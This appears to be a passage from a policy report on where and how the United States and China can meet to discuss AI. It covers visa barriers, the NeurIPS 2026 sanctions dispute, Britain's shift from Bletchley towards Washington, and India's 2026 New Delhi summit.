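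Asia Times (2026) reports that officials may also ask travellers to prove the purpose of a trip, and that anyone who issues an invitation letter is liable for its authenticity. China's State Council says immigration officers must also remind citizens to take care when travelling to "high-risk" countries, and Asia Times gives Japan as an example. A host country that fell out with Beijing might get the same label.

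### What the four hosts require

The requirements below apply to ordinary passports and short visits.

| Host | Chinese researcher | American researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No visa for up to 30 days | No visa |
| Switzerland | Schengen visa | No visa for up to 90 days |
| United Kingdom | Visitor visa | Electronic travel authorisation |
| India | Visa | Visa, with an online application |

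Singapore and China have exempted each other's citizens from visas since February 2024, so Singapore is the only one of the four that lets both sides in without a visa. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area and applies the common European list of nationalities that need a visa, so its neutrality does not affect who needs one. A host government can still ask its consulates to process its guests' applications quickly, which a private organiser cannot do.

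### When a visa takes longer than the notice

If a host sends invitations eight weeks before a meeting and a visa takes ten weeks, someone who applies on the day the invitation arrives will get the visa two weeks after the meeting.

Suppose the host invites 20 Americans, who need no visa, and 20 Chinese researchers, of whom eight already have one. If everyone who can attend does, the Chinese share falls from 50% of the 40 people invited to 29% of the 28 who attend. Those eight will probably be frequent travelers, such as well-known professors, rather than the younger researchers who run the tests. Readers of the participant list would see that fewer Chinese researchers attended, but not that the invitations went out too late for the other 12 to get visas.

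If Chinese researchers also need four weeks to get approval at home and can apply for the visa only afterwards, the host has to invite them 14 weeks ahead. If they can apply for both at once, ten weeks is enough. A meeting in Singapore, where they need no visa, would require only four weeks.

These waiting times are hypothetical, but visa delays are a real problem for conferences. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* advises people to apply for an Australian visa at least six to eight weeks before they travel. It also advises workshop authors who need an American visa to apply before they hear whether their paper has been accepted, because otherwise they would very likely not get a visa decision in time. The suggested submission date for workshop papers was 29 August, 15 weeks before the workshops.

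Short notice is one of the few barriers a host can remove by itself. Singapore announced its May 2026 meeting in February, so people invited soon afterwards had about three months' notice.

### A sanctions dispute in March 2026

On 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS organisers published an author handbook that linked to a broad database of organisations under US sanctions. The handbook implied that researchers from those organisations, and their co-authors, could not take part. The database listed dozens of Chinese companies, including the AI firms Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

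The strictest American sanctions list bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and companies on it, including providing them with services. Other lists impose narrower limits, such as a ban on buying a company's shares. The NeurIPS organisers had applied a full ban to companies that faced only narrower limits, but withdrew it four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. The Transmitter reports that the organisers replaced the link with one to a US Treasury page. By November, the eligibility section of the NeurIPS handbook simply referred authors to State Department guidelines.

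The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large state-backed federation of scientific bodies, had already responded in its *Statement* (2026). It said it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It would also no longer count papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. Chinese societies could still recognise the papers' academic influence after their own review.

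The apology did not end the boycott. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had not changed its position and that Chinese researchers were debating whether to submit. One scientist who had helped run peer review in earlier years said many of his peers had decided not to, fearing it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Others continued to take part. The organising committee for 2026 includes a researcher at Peking University and an employee of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

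Comparing countries' shares of accepted papers could show how much the boycott mattered. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the institutions behind every paper accepted in 2025. The Wire China reported that, in their analysis, China had overtaken the United States and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. If China's share fell sharply in 2026, but did not fall at other large conferences, that would suggest the boycott worked.

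Moving the meeting would not have prevented the dispute, because the NeurIPS foundation is American and must obey US sanctions wherever it meets. It had already chosen Sydney for 2026. Who runs a conference can therefore matter as much as where it is held. A Singaporean government agency probably has more freedom over whom it invites, though its American guests must still follow US law.

### Where the large conferences go

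NeurIPS met in San Diego in 2025, with additional sites in Mexico City and Copenhagen. The organisers added Mexico City partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. For 2026, they put the main meeting in Sydney, from 6 to 12 December, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris.

NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops for 2026, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Nearly all the workshop organisers got their preferred site. The published acceptance rates imply about 220 proposals for Sydney and 110 each for Paris and Atlanta, so the American site was as popular as the French one. Organisers do not seem to be avoiding the United States in general, although many of those who chose Atlanta may already live in the country and need no visa.

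Extra sites help only if researchers can get to the one they are assigned. NeurIPS guaranteed each accepted main-track paper one place at a particular site, and used a partly random process when a site was full. Authors could not change the site or the presenter afterwards, so a Chinese author assigned to Atlanta who failed to get a visa could not hand the presentation to a co-author in Georgia. The organisers said they would take "necessity" into account, which may have spared some people this problem.

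The move abroad is not permanent. NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* gives Europe as the location for 2027 and the western United States for 2028.

Singapore has hosted several large AI conferences, including the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2023, ICLR in April 2025, and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in January 2026. Such conferences make it easier to gather scientists for a diplomatic meeting, as happened in 2025. But organisers also choose Singapore for its airport and conference halls, so these conferences are only weak evidence that researchers want neutral ground.

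### What tension has done to collaboration

Three studies have measured how US–China tension affects scientists' careers and publications. They don't measure attendance, but they show how contact with Chinese colleagues can harm a researcher in the United States. All three compare changes over time. For example, if funding falls by 20% for scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 5% for similar scientists, researchers attribute the 15-point difference to the tension, on the assumption that funding for both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

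In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began in 2018. Using publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 scientists, they found that those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other foreign countries, especially when the measure of productivity took account of a paper's impact.

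*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to show that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. More went to other English-speaking countries instead. Anti-Chinese sentiment also appeared to reduce the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2–6%.

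The newest study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers science and engineering more widely. It looks at US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and matches 6,926 of them to 13,685 scientists who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, and the losses were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

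Many scientists with Chinese co-authors changed their research topics, and they lost less funding on average than those who did not. Changing topics did not protect scientists who worked in the most sensitive fields, were of Asian descent or were early in their careers.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The pandemic began soon after 2019 and may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Li and colleagues also cite survey evidence that senior scientists became less likely to apply for federal money, which may explain part of the fall in funding.

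Joint research has declined too. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years, told The Wire China that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Bucknall and colleagues found that China is American AI safety researchers' main foreign partner, which is consistent with a decline because the largest partnership can shrink and still be the largest.

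Fewer people from American institutions took part in Singapore in 2026 than in 2025. Fear of scrutiny could also help explain the drop, but the lack of a nearby conference in 2026 explains it at least as well.

### People who never apply, and people who join by video

Several of the barriers work mainly by discouraging people, and visa statistics, which count applications, refusals and revocations, leave out anyone who decided not to apply. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at another American university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

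Institutions can also prevent a visit before anyone applies for a visa. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) reports that a strategy group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised the university not to accept visitors or postdoctoral researchers with certain Chinese affiliations.

A host could measure some of this itself by publishing, for each country, how many people it invited, how many declined and how many gave travel as the reason. The barriers might be serious if Singapore had invited 40 people from Chinese institutions in 2026 and 21 came, but they would hardly matter if it had invited 22. Some people would give a polite excuse instead of the real reason, but the number of invitations alone would be useful.

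Attending by video solves only part of the problem. It requires no visa and works well for giving a prepared talk or commenting on a draft, which is much of what the scientists in Singapore had to do. But export controls and sanctions can also apply to technical help given online. People who fear surveillance are unlikely to speak frankly on a recorded call, and participants can't talk privately with a rival over lunch. Time zones make scheduling harder, since 9 a.m. in San Francisco is midnight or 1 a.m. in Beijing. NeurIPS still expects the presenter of each accepted paper to attend in person.

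## The United Kingdom from Bletchley Park to closer alignment with Washington

In 2023, Britain got American and Chinese officials to endorse the same declaration on AI. Since then it has signed agreements with the United States on technology, supply chains and minerals, and has twice described itself as a go-between. The common account of a British drift towards Washington is roughly right for technology and trade, but China was outside Britain's work on safety testing from the start, and in late 2026 Britain was asking for global standards while Trump rejected global control of AI.

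### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China against the wishes of some in his Conservative Party. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said Britain could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations", according to HuffPost UK. A week earlier, news had broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to label China a threat.

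Liz Truss, a former prime minister and the best-known objector, asked Sunak to reconsider inviting China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that she wanted him to work with allies instead. In her letter, which The Independent quotes, she argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She also noted that the government was already removing the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and thought the same concerns should have decided the guest list.

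Sunak invited China to most of the summit. Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a meeting on safety and security risks, the South China Morning Post reported. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the record of the second day's session on testing, lists ten governments, the European Union and ten AI companies, none of them Chinese.

The summit's main text was open to everyone. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It concerns "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which the signatories accepted could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They undertook to:

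- build a shared scientific understanding of the risks;
- develop their own policies according to risk, cooperating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again.

None of this was legally binding, and no government had to test a model or stop a company from releasing one. The firmest language in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave companies building the most powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for those systems' safety.

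Bletchley did better on attendance than either of Singapore's scientific meetings, because China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The United States and China also accepted a common text. It is harder to show that Bletchley changed their conduct, since the government talks that Biden and Xi agreed on soon afterwards could have happened without it.

An American ally could evidently host China in 2023, but taking part was easy for Beijing, which gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration and gained a place among the countries discussing the rules. Wu used the occasion to call for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms, which would help a country trying to catch up.

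### Paris, February 2025

By the time of the Paris summit, Labour had taken power in Britain under Keir Starmer after winning the July 2024 election, and Trump had returned to office in the United States in January 2025.

Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. Britain and the United States did not sign it. Fifteen months earlier, Britain had persuaded China to join another general declaration about AI.

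The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and a better answer to "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Twycross (2025), used almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Downing Street also told reporters the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

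This explanation has some merit. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), focuses on the public interest, development goals and narrowing digital divides rather than the dangerous models discussed at Bletchley. The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he wanted to avoid excessive regulation. If both governments meant what they said, Britain found the text too weak and the United States disliked its overall direction.

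Two other points make the official account less convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Governments can also sign a weak text and ask for a stronger one next time, as Britain in effect did at Bletchley.

After the American objections became public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the United States an "unignorable force" and said Britain was still negotiating. A day later, the prime minister's spokesman said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position", a claim that is hard to take at face value. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports both remarks.

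The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested a third reading, that the refusal was a signal to markets and trading partners rather than a major change of policy. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

### A new name, a technology agreement and Pax Silica

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had launched it around the time of the Bletchley summit. Kyle said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. His stated aim was to protect the public while helping the economy to grow. The timing suggests Washington's influence, because Vance had just complained in Paris about too much attention to safety. But Britain made the change before the United States, whose own institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025.

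The Technology Prosperity Deal followed on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. On AI, the two countries planned to promote exports and have their institutes work together on measurement and standards. The British government argued for the deal mainly on economic grounds, citing £31 billion of investment that American technology companies had promised.

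On 12 December 2025, Britain signed the declaration that founded Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. Australia's Department of Industry lists Britain among the seven signatories in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Stratfor's *U.S., Five Others To Sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), published the same day, did not include Britain among the expected signatories. London may have decided late, or the advance list may have been incomplete.

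Within days, Washington suspended work on the technology agreement because it was unhappy with the progress of wider trade talks. Joining Pax Silica did not immediately earn Britain easier treatment, if ministers had hoped it would. The suspension showed that the United States would use technology cooperation to get concessions on trade. This leaves Britain exposed to American pressure, whether or not such pressure explains any of its earlier steps.

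### Dealings with Beijing in 2026

Starmer went to Beijing the following month. He and Xi affirmed their commitment to a "consistent, long-term, and strategic partnership", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* that the two sides also agreed to resume a high-level security dialogue.

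AI had little visible part in the results. Caixin Global (2026) describes 12 cooperation documents on trade, food, culture, market regulation and law enforcement. The documents listed by the Commons Business and Trade Committee include cooperation on organised crime, vocational training and domiciliary care.

Five days after the visit ended, the British minister Seema Malhotra was in Washington to sign a critical minerals partnership intended to make Britain less dependent on China. She spoke of "working as close allies" to build resilient supply chains (Hug, 2026, *Britain signs critical minerals deal with Trump administration*). The British government evidently considered selling more to China compatible with relying on it less.

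Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and soon took more interest in global AI rules. In September he told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with the expertise of the AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham planned to seek a global AI agreement in 2027, when Britain would chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham said warnings from people who knew the technology had made him reconsider.

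The next day, in a speech to the United Nations, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. He also promised common global principles and standards, hours after Trump had rejected any global scheme to control AI, as Stan (2026) describes in *'Rise to this moment'*. Burnham was offering to broker between two powers while forming a defence partnership with one of them.

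Beijing already had reasons to doubt the offer, and in November it said so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that China was "highly likely" to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She had an interest in discrediting the warning, but her reply still meant that one of the two sides was publicly questioning Britain's good faith as a broker.

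Burnham pressed on. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can detect failures and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

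He also offered other countries the institute's expertise. The institute's test results are probably the most useful thing Britain could bring as a host, but they have limits. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

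The American government is the more obvious obstacle to the compact. A White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Burnham's four guardrails may not require a new body, so he has some room to negotiate. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

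### What remained open to China

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest lasting result of the Bletchley summit. Britain used the summit to commission a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, as the government told Parliament, and it became a regular international survey of evidence on AI's abilities and risks. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's institute provides the secretariat and kept that role after changing its name.

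China and about 30 other governments and international bodies each nominated a member of the report's international advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, who helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were among the senior advisers to the first edition. The report describes evidence and does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for scientists from both blocs to take part and lets a government send an expert without accepting any of the conclusions.

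The network of AI safety institutes is on the American side of the divide between AI blocs. Its ten founding members, in 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing, which China did not attend. The group of governments that test models together was therefore much the same before Labour's election win, Trump's return to office and the launch of Pax Silica.

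Direct official contact with China on AI has been much more limited. When Foreign Secretary David Lammy visited Beijing in October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few subjects on which both countries could gain. The security dialogue that Starmer revived could cover AI safety.

On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for cooperation with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety testing. She announced no agreement or timetable, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She also repeated that China was a security challenge for Britain. Her call is unusual for a spy chief and suggests that the wish to talk to Beijing extends well beyond the officials who organise summits. It also suggests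 that the two governments do not yet have a good hotline.

London also remains useful as a venue. China's vice-premier went there for trade talks with the Americans in June 2025, four months after Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The talks took place before Pax Silica, and there has been no comparable test since.

### Was it a drift, and what caused it?

Britain moved closer to the United States on investment, minerals, supply chains and defence. The two were already close on safety testing. Britain sided with Washington on global rules in Paris, but by late 2026 it was pushing for something Trump had rejected. The description of Britain as moving steadily from bridge to bloc member therefore fits only the first four subjects.

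At least four causes could have produced the moves towards Washington, and each has some support.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Vance's speech in Paris, the suspended technology agreement | Messages linking trade terms to British AI policy |
| A change of government | Labour took office between Bletchley and Paris | Labour papers from before the election that already planned these steps |
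| A turn towards growth | A government plan in January 2025 to expand the use of AI | Treasury advice on what signing in Paris would cost in investment |
| A narrower idea of safety | The institute's new name and its focus on security | Internal plans for the new name, and their dates |

Starmer published the growth plan a week before Trump's inauguration, so it was not a response to anything the new president had done in office, although British ministers had known since November that Trump had won. The narrower idea of safety was already present at Sunak's summit, which focused on the most powerful models and their catastrophic misuse. Critics at the time complained that the summit neglected harms such as discrimination. Kyle took that narrower focus further when he renamed the AI Safety Institute.

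The change of party explains less than one might expect. Conservatives objected to China's presence at Bletchley more loudly than Labour did, and a Labour prime minister went to Beijing. Policy on global rules became bolder after Burnham replaced Starmer, though the governing party and the US president stayed the same. A run of alarming AI incidents in the same months could also explain that change.

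Other allies' choices suggest that American pressure was not the whole explanation. Canada, Japan and Australia also depend on the United States for their security, and all three signed in Paris. Still, Washington may have pressed Britain harder, or Britain may have had more to lose because it was hoping for a trade agreement.

Following one country makes it hard to tell why it acted, because the competing explanations predict the same events. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Britain refused to sign in Paris because of American pressure or for its own reasons. If a refusal was 80% likely under pressure and 60% likely without it, learning that Britain refused raises the probability of pressure only from 50% to 57%. One dated document would be stronger evidence than several further steps in the sequence. If an official memo turned up, written before the American position was known,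 that advised ministers not to sign, and such a memo was five times as likely to exist when Britain had its own reasons, the probability of pressure would fall to about 21%.

Further steps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. A government that has just signed a technology agreement with Washington is more likely to join a supply-chain coalition three months later, whatever its original motive. British archives usually open after 20 years, so the decisive papers may not be public until the 2040s.

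The G20 presidency is an earlier and more limited test. If Britain drops its standards after American objections, pressure will look like a stronger explanation, especially if China and most other members were ready to accept them. If Britain keeps them and Trump agrees to some, it will have won a concession from its own ally, as theory predicts an allied host will. China's agreement would be harder to credit to London, since Beijing has long said it wants international rules.

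## India as a non-aligned host in 2026

In February 2026, India got the United States and China to endorse the same declaration on AI, a year after Washington refused to sign the Paris declaration. The day before the new declaration came out, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition. India could evidently still attract both powers to a summit, but there is little sign that it has mediated between them. Its declaration avoided the questions on which they disagree.

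### What India wanted from the summit

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first held in a developing country. India invited about 140 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*. Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, puts attendance at nearly 200,000 over five days.

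NDTV reports that India presented the summit as a bridge between advanced economies and developing countries, which is a different gap from the one between Washington and Beijing. India's argument for closing that gap starts with who owns the technology. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), which met while India chaired BRICS, said that AI capability was concentrated in a few countries and firms and that this was deepening the digital divide. Poorer countries could end up paying for systems that they did not help design and that do not work in their languages.

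India has some standing to make this case because it shares the problem, with 22 official languages and too little computing power of its own. But American companies want to enter its huge market, which gives it bargaining power that most of the countries it hopes to speak for lack.

### Who came from Washington and Beijing

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also names under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and the ambassador to India. The group was senior, though the United States had sent its vice-president to Paris.

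China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, the same rank as its delegate at Bletchley. Officials from the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy also attended, according to I-AIIG (2026), an institute at Tsinghua University. The institute's vice-dean, Liang Zheng, had been the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups and commented on the final documents over several rounds of consultation.

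Few other Chinese participants seem to have come. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one attendee called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" and notes that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes the thin Chinese presence as a sign of growing geopolitical competition. The holiday is a simpler explanation for the absence of companies and scientists, although India chose the dates. Visas were probably not the main obstacle for officials, since India's embassy in Beijing had reached out to arrange them, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India's AI Summit amid improving ties*.

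The two delegation leaders took opposite positions on global rules. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He complained that the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and offered other countries American chips, models and financing. Chen presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and urged countries to carry out a UN resolution on building AI capacity.

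### A declaration without the word "safety"

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which India called chakras. It mostly offers named initiatives, and the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) describes nearly all of them as voluntary. The main initiatives are listed below.

| Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources |
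| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Trusted AI Commons | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity |
| Guiding principles for reskilling | Preparing workers for an AI-driven economy |

The endorsers did not promise to fund or join any of these. They "take note of" most of them and "recognize" the rest.

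Most of the declaration is about access and development. Its short passage on secure and trusted AI says that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and favours voluntary, industry-led measures. The words "safety", "risk" and "governance" do not appear in the text, whereas the Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm.

India's choice of emphasis is defensible, because a government that cannot afford computing power has a more immediate problem than a model that might escape its developers' control. But countries that import AI are also exposed to its failures, which is one reason Singapore's ministers press for safety. India could have given both subjects more room, though the United States might not have signed if it had.

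Safety did feature at the edges of the summit, in activities that did not need the consent of some 90 governments. AI Safety Connect and the Brookings Institution held an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety, and a researcher from the Tsinghua institute took part. Singapore announced its second scientific meeting at the summit. Companies also made voluntary commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

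The declaration hardly changed at the summit. A draft dated 10 February, circulated among EU governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small corrections, such as "to foster" for "to fostering". Fortune (2026) reports that the declaration came out late on Saturday, 21 February, a day later than expected. Since the wording had barely changed, officials may have spent the extra day collecting endorsements.

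### Who endorsed it, and who did not

The number of endorsers rose from 88 countries and organisations on 21 February to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. By comparison, 60 national governments had signed in Paris.

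All 27 EU member states endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam and Turkey did not endorse it. This is a weak result for a summit meant to give developing countries a voice. Some governments may have lacked the staff to follow the working groups, and others may not have replied in time.

The list cannot settle this, because it does not show whom India invited. The host decides who takes part in these summits, so Pakistan may have declined an invitation or never received one. An endorsement also does not prove attendance, since Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala added their names after the summit ended.

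The public record has other gaps. Without the working groups' earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed stronger language on safety or, if so, which government removed it. According to the Tsinghua account, Chen held talks with representatives of several countries, but the account does not name the countries or show whether Chen met Kratsios. Such a meeting would be much better evidence of bridging than two signatures on the same list.

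### A dispute with one power and dependence on the other

India's relations with China were improving when the summit took place. Soldiers from both countries had died in a border clash in 2020, and India had responded by banning TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It had also begun to require government approval for investment from neighbouring countries. Tensions had eased by early 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *China Likely To Send Delegation To India's AI Summit Amid Improving Ties* (2026), but the two countries had not settled their border dispute.

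Chinese observers saw India's invitation as a balancing move, a view that appeared in *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025), which the Chinese state media outlet Global Times published seven weeks before the summit. ThePrint, an Indian news site that follows Chinese commentary, found writers who thought New Delhi wanted to become a third pole beyond the United States and China, which would make India a competitor as well as a host.

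India relies on the United States for much of the technology it would need to compete. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, argues that no other partner offers as much computing power or scientific research. He also recalls how quickly access can change. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries and capped the number of advanced chips it could import. The Trump administration then repealed the rule.

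### Joining Pax Silica during the summit

India became the tenth signatory of Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, according to The Wire. The United States had invited it the month before. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, signed alongside two American officials on the sidelines of the summit.

The two governments also issued a joint statement on AI, which goes further than the coalition's concern with supply chains. In the text published in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), they say they want to move "beyond the paralysis of fear", promise regulation that favours innovation, and call failing to lead in AI a significant risk for "the free world". In return, India gets a stated intention to cooperate on access to computing power and processors. "The free world" plainly excludes China,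 so the phrase is hard to reconcile with India standing between the camps.

Trade may have influenced when India signed. India's relations with the United States were poor in 2025 because of tariffs and Trump's involvement in that year's conflict between India and Pakistan. Earlier in February, the two governments had announced a framework for a trade deal, and Washington had removed a 25% tariff it had imposed to punish India for buying Russian oil. A further cut in American tariffs was still pending when India signed. Hours later, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Washington was preparing to lower.

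Raja Mohan's explanation is that India joined Pax Silica to get chips, investment and less dependence on Chinese minerals. This accounts for what India did next better than a wish for lower tariffs alone, which might have left it regretting the decision by that evening. In June, Indian officials went to the second Pax Silica summit in Washington and asked whether the United States might cut off AI systems after supplying them. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reports that Krishnan came away with "an understanding" that it would not. This gives India little protection, because another administration could change the policy again.

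At the June summit, India was one of 35 countries that signed a statement in favour of light, pro-growth regulation of AI, according to Spanda AI Brief's *India Joins 34 Nations in Landmark AI Opportunity Statement* (2026).

### Outside WAICO, chairing BRICS

India did not join the 29 countries that founded WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil. Ten African countries were founders, almost as many as endorsed India's declaration, even though joining a treaty organisation is a bigger step.

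Before a regional summit in China in 2025, Indian officials had been open to a joint text that welcomed China's planned global AI organisation without committing India to join, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. An opinion article, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons for staying out. It warns that India could lose influence over AI rules while most of its BRICS partners help to write them.

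American pressure also grew. In August, Reuters reported that Washington planned to tell its partners to choose a side in the AI race with China (*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The following month, India hosted the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia. In a joint declaration, the leaders said that AI offered "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). They also expressed serious concern about unilateral tariffs (Hindustan Times, *Terror, tariffs and AI*, 2026). India had therefore not cut itself off from China's partners, but a BRICS summit cannot bring China and the United States together because the United States is not a member.

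### Was India still a bridge?

Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India was the player most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China. Supporters of India's role can point to the list of countries that endorsed the Delhi declaration, which includes China, although India had just joined Pax Silica, an American coalition. A mild text does not guarantee that everyone will sign, since Washington refused the Paris statement even though it was also non-binding. India was not the only host in Pax Silica, as Singapore was already a member when it brought Chinese companies to its scientific meeting in May.

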